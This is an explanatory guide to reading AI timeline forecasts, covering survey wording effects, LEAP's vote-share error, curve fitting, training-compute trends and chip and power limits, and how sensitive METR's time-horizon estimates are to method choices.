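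A second experiment within the survey varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI became 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any curve fitting.

| Respondents had to supply | Median answers about HLMI |
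|---|---|
| Years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

For a date 20 years away, the first group's answers imply a 50% chance and the second group's imply 30%. After curve fitting, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34, or in about 2040 and 2057. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers and falls between their separate dates.

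This matters outside the survey too. The head of department wants a probability for a fixed date, the end of 2028, while Metaculus's AGI questions and LEAP's ask forecasters about dates. If she reads the probability off a curve of dates, it may be higher than the one the same forecasters would have given if asked about 2028 directly.

Adamczewski would treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. His preferred method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His practical reason is that pooling would make it harder to report only one of the dates. Of seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, which comes from the tasks wording. But the 2073 date averages over a contradiction between the two sets of answers that nobody has explained. For a planning document, it is safer to record both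 dates and treat the gap between them as a sign of how loosely the respondents held their views about the distant future.

### A share of votes that looked like a probability

The 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 in LEAP's first report, from November 2025, was really a predicted share of the panel's votes. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together:

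- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The experts had answered the last question, a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

Even if an expert reasons perfectly, her forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from her probability of rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people will be easily impressed. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 36% is her best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

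Working backwards from the published 23% is no easier, because the result depends on how the experts thought the panel would vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Many experts probably didn't do any of this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities after all, but nobody can tell which ones.

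The institute had corrected its wording by early December, but it defended the question by arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could easily have asked for the plain probability too, as titotal suggests. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that. The uncorrected number still spread to a December 2025 blog post, which repeats it as a "23% chance" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

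LEAP's AGI question doesn't have this defect, because its answer is the probability of a definite event, that a majority of panelists will agree AGI exists. But the event is still a vote, so if the panel takes three years to be convinced, it will happen three years after AGI arrives.

### Removing a condition

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected AGI dates from LEAP's experts on the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that agreement. The head of department has to remove this assumption before comparing the dates with a forecast made without it.

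The general rule is to work out the probability in the case where the condition holds and in the case where it fails, and to weight each by how likely that case is:

P(by year t) = P(by t, if the condition holds) × P(it holds) + P(by t, if it fails) × P(it fails)

For LEAP, the second part is zero for every year before 2100, since an event that doesn't happen before 2100 can't happen by, say, 2050. The calculation is therefore just a multiplication by 0.8.

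| By | If it happens before 2100 | With the condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. The middle column is then at 50/80 = 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives 2057. The headline date of 2050 was therefore seven years too early if read as an unconditional forecast. If the experts had given the event less than a 50% chance of happening before 2100, the unconditional median would not fall in this century.

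The condition in the HLMI question is harder to remove because AI Impacts didn't ask how likely a major disruption to science is, so the head of department has to supply her own numbers. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a disruption before 2047, and that it would reduce the chance of HLMI by that year to 20%, the 50% becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47%. The condition makes little difference here, so she can keep the 50% figure.

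Multiplying LEAP's two medians gives only an approximation, because the median of a set of products may not equal the product of the medians.

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's unconditional probability is 47.5%. The shortcut works better when the people who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. If A had said 20%, B 50% and C 80% in the second column, the products would be 12%, 40% and 76%, with a median of exactly 40%. Views on AGI probably follow roughly this pattern, so the 20%, 40% and 60% are likely to be close, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

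### Drawing a curve through a few published points

LEAP's figures don't directly cover 2028, the year the college cares about. A straight line is usually good enough for estimating values between two published points. For values outside that range, the head of department needs a complete curve, and the usual way to get one is to choose a family of distributions and find the member that passes through the points.

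AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a common alternative that can be fitted by hand.

The first step is to convert dates into waiting times, measured from the start of 2026 to the start of each forecast year. LEAP's unconditional figures become 20% within 13 years and 60% within 39 years. On a standard bell curve, 20% of the area lies below −0.842 and 60% below 0.253. The spread of the log-normal is therefore (ln 39 − ln 13) / (0.253 + 0.842) = 1.00, and its center is ln 39 − 0.253 × 1.00 = 3.41. The median waiting time is e^3.41, or about 30 years. The gamma has no such simple formula, but a spreadsheet's solver finds a shape of 1.45 and a scale of 27.5 years.

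| By the start of | LEAP, condition removed | Gamma | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | – | 3% | 1% |
| 2039 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| 2065 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 86% | 81% |

Both curves were fitted to pass through the 2039 and 2065 points, and both come within a percentage point of the 2050 figure, which the fit didn't use. They differ more in the tails. By the end of 2028, the gamma gives three times the probability that the log-normal does, and a straight line from zero in 2026 gives about 5%. The gamma reaches 90% in 2110 and the log-normal in 2135. The log-normal is closer to LEAP's own figure for 2100, which is some reason to prefer it for late dates but little reason to prefer it for early ones. LEAP's forecasts are therefore best read as giving a probability somewhere between 1% and 5% for the end of 2028.

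Both curves also eventually rise to 100%, which implies that AGI is certain to arrive. Some of LEAP's remaining 20% may come from people who think it never will. Estimates of dates after 2100 should therefore include a separate probability for "never", set aside before fitting a curve.

When a prediction has three published points, a two-parameter curve generally can't fit them all. Adamczewski found a respondent to the AI Impacts survey who gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but under the gamma distribution fitted to that respondent's answers, the chance was 99.98%.

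The fitting method minimised the squared gaps in probability, so a ten-point miss counted the same near 100% as near 50%, even though near 100% it turned "probably" into "certainly". Such misfits hardly moved the survey's combined curve because most individual fits were acceptable, but someone who fits a single forecast has no other fits to dilute a bad one.

The writer Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to the last two figures and left out the first, since "more than 10%" isn't a point on a curve. The fitted curve gave 24% by 2030. That doesn't strictly contradict what Karnofsky wrote, but it is a much bolder claim about the near future than he had made, and Epoch AI warned readers that the extrapolation would miss parts of his view. Fitted numbers should be labelled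 as such, and the curve should be checked against anything the forecaster has said about the early years, even if it was vague.

With the dates converted, the head of department can compare two sources at the same point. Metaculus's harder question had a 25% date of March 2028 and a median of November 2030, and a straight line between them gives about 33% by the end of 2028. The figure for LEAP's experts is 1% to 5%. A gap of roughly thirty points remains after removing the condition and matching the dates.

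Some of that gap must come from the definitions, since passing four tests is easier than doing every office job in the economy, and no panel has to vote on the result. The model car, however, makes the four tests harder. The LEAP answers are also about six months older. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates. Both figures describe something broader than her own question, which is about a week of programming. She should keep them as separate entries rather than average them into a 2028 probability for an event that neither group was asked about.

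## Comparing published forecasts of computing power

Forecasts of training compute have been reaching their target dates since 2018, while no forecast of AGI has done so yet. Nearly everyone who publishes a figure for training compute also means the same thing by it. Such a figure doesn't answer the head of department's question by itself. But models trained with more compute have tended to be better, at programming as at other things, so a figure for 2028 would help her judge how much improvement is still to come from increases in compute.

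### OpenAI's trend and the replies to it

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of well-known AI results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Where it could, OpenAI counted the operations needed to process one training example, tripled that number to include the learning step, and multiplied by the number of examples processed in training. Otherwise it assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, and multiplied that speed by the number of chips and the training time. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the compute used differs by a factor of 300,000 across the results.

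The computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about 18 times in just over five years, or once every 3.4 months, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI thought the fast growth could last several more years, partly because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also warned that no one can tell from a past trend how long it will continue.

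Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the largest training runs would become too expensive for the trend to continue. He used the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI had first published, which means tenfold growth in compute every 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.3 years. Carey set the ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, which is roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, so costs could rise 20,000-fold before reaching that ceiling, which would take 4.5 to 5.5 years. (Carey's own answer is five to six years, because he made a small error in combining the two growth rates.) A company that could spend $20 billion would reach its limit about a year earlier. Hardware a thousand times cheaper would add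 only three or four years.

Carey calculated that if the trend continued for another 3.5 years, the largest training run would use more computation than is needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, based on a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power. He did not conclude that advanced AI was far off.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the same data could support longer timelines. A forecaster who assumed that the compute behind leading AI systems doubled every 18 months would have attributed the progress since 2012 to a 12-fold increase, or fewer than four doublings. If compute had actually doubled 18 times, each doubling produced only about a fifth as much progress as she thought. The growth would also be harder to sustain than she had believed. Both corrections would push her forecast later. Garfinkel noted that drug companies likewise treat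 it as bad news when research spending soars but discoveries do not.

Garfinkel accepted that faster compute growth brings the date of advanced AI forward in only one case, when separate evidence shows that some fixed amount of compute is enough. Cotra's biological anchors report later made this kind of argument, using the brain and evolution as evidence. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make such an argument convincing. He and the optimists therefore disagreed about how to learn what advanced AI requires, and more data on compute growth could not settle that disagreement.

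### What happened next

By Carey's figure, AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, the largest model when OpenAI released it in May 2020, used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute had less than doubled in 31 months, while the 2018 trend implied nine doublings. By one count from early 2021, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times in the three years before OpenAI's post and less than once in the three years after it, so the trend seemed to have ended at about the time of the post.

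GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. The table shows how accurately someone starting from GPT-3 would have predicted the largest training run by that month under each of three assumptions.

| Assumption after May 2020 | Largest run by March 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months, as in 2018 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| One doubling every three years, as in 2018–2021 | 6 × 10²³ |
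| Growth of 4 to 5 times a year | 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The forecast that the trend would continue was about 14 times too high, and the forecast that it had ended was about 35 times too low. The 2021 count correctly showed that the 3.4-month doubling had stopped, but anyone who concluded that growth had stopped would have greatly underestimated computing power two years later.

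The third row uses a growth rate from a May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. It is accurate partly because Epoch AI estimated the rate from data that included GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore repeated the estimate using only models from before GPT-3. Growth came out at 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on which models it counted, which gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. A careful forecaster could have published this range, which contains the correct figure, in 2020.

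The choice of models still matters in the full data.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| The ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
| The ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs | From 2018 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
| The ten largest, with them | From 2018 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) |
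| The ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |

The AlphaGo programs used most of their compute to play simulated games, which makes them hard to compare with the other models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, so AlphaGo Zero exaggerated both OpenAI's trend and the stall that followed it. The figure for language models is high because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, after which their growth fell to about five times a year. Anyone who extrapolated the rate of 9.5 times a year would have mistaken this catching up for progress at the frontier.

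### The estimates in late 2026

The 5 November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. A July copy of Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% interval of four to six for that factor. The same copy lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

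Either growth slowed or companies stopped giving outsiders enough information to measure it. Epoch AI says it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. Its estimate of fivefold annual growth therefore mostly describes 2020 to 2025, even though the page is dated November 2026.

Estimates for single models also vary in quality. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gives Grok 3 a figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ and labels it high-precision, because it knew the hardware and the training time. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equivalent to about six months of growth at the current rate. The head of department also can't use these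 inferred figures to check whether compute predicts scores, because they were derived from scores.

A second complication is that the best model may not be the one with the most training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the earlier pattern of each generation using about a hundred times as much compute as the last.

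Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, and in post-training, developers refine how it answers questions and solves problems. Pre-training used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million under the old methods. OpenAI faced competition and had little time, so it focused on post-training a smaller model.

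Epoch AI expects this saving in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. But the saving lasted long enough to make forecasts of ability based on compute alone less accurate. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year.

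### Chips, spending and electricity

Training compute is the total number of operations in one training run, while installed capacity is the number of operations that all of a company's chips could do each second. Forecasters measure capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's capacity and the electrical power that its data centers can draw.

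| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's electrical power tripled each year, and its computing capacity grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Capacity rose 17-fold over the two years, but in that time OpenAI released a flagship model trained with less compute than the one before. About half of the 2025 capacity served customers, and the rest went to research and training. In 2024, Epoch AI found that experiments used more of OpenAI's compute than final training runs and serving customers combined.

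At 30% of top speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for more than thirty training runs the size of Grok 4's. A company with that much capacity can make its largest run several times larger without buying more chips if it diverts computing from other work.

The published growth rates are far apart even when they are all correct.

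| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | × 5 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | × 4 |
| Cost of training runs | × 3.5 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | × 3 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | × 2.5 |
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.49 |

The two spending rates come from a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the others come from its trends page. If "AI compute grows 2.5 times a year" appears in one article and "five times" in another, the figures are probably from different rows of this table, not conflicting estimates of the same rate.

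The leading labs' computing capacity can't grow faster than the world's forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The industry's spending on chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would then have to more than double annually for the labs' capacity to keep quadrupling.

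### Why growth may slow before the money runs out

In an article on lead times, Epoch AI argues that growth will slow well before it reaches a ceiling like Carey's. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will pay for one step, wait to see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, grows with the size of the step.

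| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035. A simple calculation gives the same result if each round of investment multiplies the stock by 2.2 and the first round takes a year. Since 2.2 is about a third of the way to ten on a logarithmic scale, each further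 round takes about four months longer than the one before. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds, which add up to 9.3 years instead of the 5.3 they would take at a year each.

The result depends heavily on the rule of thumb. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the same calculation gives 2032. The table also has exceptions, such as xAI's first Colossus data center, which took 122 days to build.

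So far, lenders have not waited as long as the argument assumes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of which Anthropic's partners arranged before its revenue soared in 2026. Two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to absorb part of the losses if the payments stopped. The lenders evidently financed a large expansion before seeing what the previous one had earned. Construction time is harder to shorten, and Epoch AI's trends page now puts it at 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data center.

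Even if the argument is right, it applies only to a company's total stock of compute. Epoch AI expects that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two while growth in the stock slows, because companies can use a larger share of it for training runs.

### Forecasts of the largest future run

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. In a December 2025 copy of RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd gave 81% for an American developer and 55% for a foreign one. (Both can happen, so the two needn't add up to 100%.)

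Grok 4's training compute was already half of the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold in July 2025. If the record grew fourfold a year, it would have passed the threshold in January 2026, seventeen months before the deadline, so 81% is a cautious forecast. Forecasters may partly be allowing for the chance that a model passes the threshold but isn't counted, because the question relies on statements from developers or estimates from Epoch AI, and neither may be available.

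An older Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, included a forecast for the end of 2030. In an October 2024 copy, the median for that date was 71.9 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 6 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would pass that median in early 2027. The question closed in March 2025, before Grok 4 existed, so its figure is best left out of a current estimate. Metaculus forecasters also underestimated the cost of the most expensive run in one year that has resolved ($128 million against an actual $178 million), though they have overestimated on other compute questions.

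Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a model-based forecast by multiplying investment by computing power per dollar and by the length of the training run. In its middle scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion in 2030, compared with $30 billion in the cautious scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI first tried higher investment in the middle and aggressive scenarios, but lowered it after finding that the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

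### From Grok 4 to mid-2028

Students who start the college's course in autumn 2028 will use models that finished training by about the middle of that year. To estimate those models' training compute, the head of department can start from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and multiply by 64, 125 or 1,000, which correspond to three years of growth at four, five or ten times a year. Ten times a year is roughly OpenAI's 2018 trend.

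She then has to work out how many chips each result would require. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, but runs of more than about nine months don't make sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will do better. In nine months, one H100 at 30% of its top speed performs about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing each result by that figure gives the number of H100s needed.

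To estimate electricity use, an analyst can start from OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025 and assume two more years of improvement at the recent pace, which lowers it to about 0.6. To estimate cost, she can multiply Epoch AI's $500 million figure for Grok 4 by the growth in compute, then divide by 1.49 for each year to account for cheaper computing.

| | × 4 a year | × 5 a year | × 10 a year |
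|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, mid-2028 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100-equivalents for nine months | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | 70 million |
| Power | 2.7 GW | 5.4 GW | 43 GW |
| Cost of the run | $10 billion | $19 billion | $150 billion |

She can rule out the tenfold case. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, it will have about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the tenfold case needs more than three times as many for a single run. That run would also cost more than OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in August 2026, which *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts at a rate of $105 billion a year. New data centers can't close the gap, because a gigawatt-scale site had to be under construction by late 2025 to be ready by the end of 2027.

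OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so growth of five times a year is not ruled out by money, but chips are a tighter limit. If half of the 20 million chips serve customers, a nine-month training run would use nearly nine-tenths of the other half, leaving little for the experiments that have been using most of the research chips. A three-month run would need 26 million chips, more than the whole fleet. With growth of four times a year, the nine-month run would leave more than half of the research chips free, but it would still be too large for any single known site, so the developer would have to link several. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could perform only about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations between then and July.

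Training runs will also stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continues, losing the 1.4-fold yearly contribution from longer runs would reduce growth in training compute from five times a year to about 3.6 (5/1.4).

All of this limits how high the estimate can be. There is much less evidence for how low it can be, because Epoch AI's July summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest run by mid-2026 was only 10²⁷ FLOP, two years of fourfold annual growth would give 1.6 × 10²⁸, and a real slowdown would give less. A reasonable entry for mid-2028 is therefore about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an 80% range from 5 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁸. She should note beside it that the entry forecasts the largest run that takes place, which may be several times larger than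 the largest one that anyone outside the company can measure.

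## Testing a forecast that rests on one trend line

The head of department wants to know whether a model could do a programmer's week of work. METR's time horizon is a much better guide to that than training compute, which measures how much goes into a model. The horizon has grown so steadily since 2019 that she could extend a line through METR's points and read off a date. Many published forecasts do little more than this. She can test them by redoing the calculation with other reasonable choices and seeing how far the date moves.

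### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The human time for most of them is the geometric mean of professionals' successful times, and for the rest it is a researcher's estimate. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

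P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is far below h when the curve is shallow.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Its β is therefore about 0.6, and the curve gives these chances of success:

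| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The last two rows are already extrapolations, because METR has no task longer than 30 hours.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, corrects some common misreadings of them. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI systems usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that the system works alone for that long. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the system doesn't have a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks close to its own two-hour horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as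 a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often need much less time, and may finish a 40-hour task in only a day or two.

### Three speeds from one set of points

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, which differ by more than a factor of two. The 2025 paper that introduced the measure, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), gives a slightly longer one. To get from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours, the horizon must grow 13.9-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, the month arrives on these dates:

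| Points used | Doubling time | Growth per year | AI completes month-long tasks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 2025 paper | 207 days | × 3.4 | April 2028 |
| Since 2019, January 2026 table | 197 days | × 3.6 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 | January 2027 |

The long window has the most points, but it mixes today's agents with GPT-2, which could only manage tasks of a few seconds. The short window describes current methods best but has the fewest points. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 and none for the period since 2024. If a forecaster quotes only one of these rates, the reader should ask why, because the choice can shift the forecast by 15 months.

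The starting point matters about as much. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. At 131 days per doubling, a true value of 66 hours would have put month-long tasks in July 2026, and a true value of 5.3 hours would put them in November 2027. Starting from whichever model holds the record is also risky, because a record is more likely than an ordinary reading to include some luck. Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. With a 207-day doubling time, the forecast for week-long tasks is August 2027 if it starts from Opus 4.5 and January 2027 if it starts from Opus 4.6.

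The choice between 50% and 80% success makes an even bigger difference. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the same three doubling times can apply to both.

| Task and success rate | 89 days | 131 days | 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week, 50% | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Month, 50% | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Week, 80% | May 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
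| Month, 80% | November 2027 | August 2028 | February 2030 |

A system that fails half the time needs somebody to check everything it does, so it isn't really working "unaided". The third row, which uses an 80% success rate, suits the head of department's question better. Even 80% may be too low, but METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure 99%.

### One correction and a handful of tasks

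A mistake in METR's fitting program made every curve too shallow until March 2026. The program penalised steep curves, which is a standard technique for avoiding extreme values. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays a forecast by only a third of a doubling, or one to two months. The penalty had also made growth look faster, because it raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The doubling times in the January table are probably a little too short because they predate the fix.

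In the same note, METR analysed the Opus 4.6 results in other defensible ways. The last column shows how much later the forecast date for month-long tasks would be under each analysis, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | 2 months |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 3 months |
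| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 3 months |
| Private tasks and adjusted times | 5 h 20 min | 5 months |

In the second row, a system that never fails an easy task has a shorter measured horizon than Opus 4.6, even though it would be the better system. The standard curve doesn't easily fit a system that does 12-hour tasks but sometimes fails a two-minute one. Accounting for those failures requires a shallow curve, which keeps the predicted success rate high for much longer tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit.

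Five public tasks in AI research account for much of the difference between Opus 4.6's standard and private-only readings. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0% and Opus 4.6 had 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but a handful of tasks of a kind that suits the model can add nearly five hours to its horizon.

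There are few long tasks to dilute such effects. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the record moved during 2025. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. METR reckons that four-fifths of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Researchers probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

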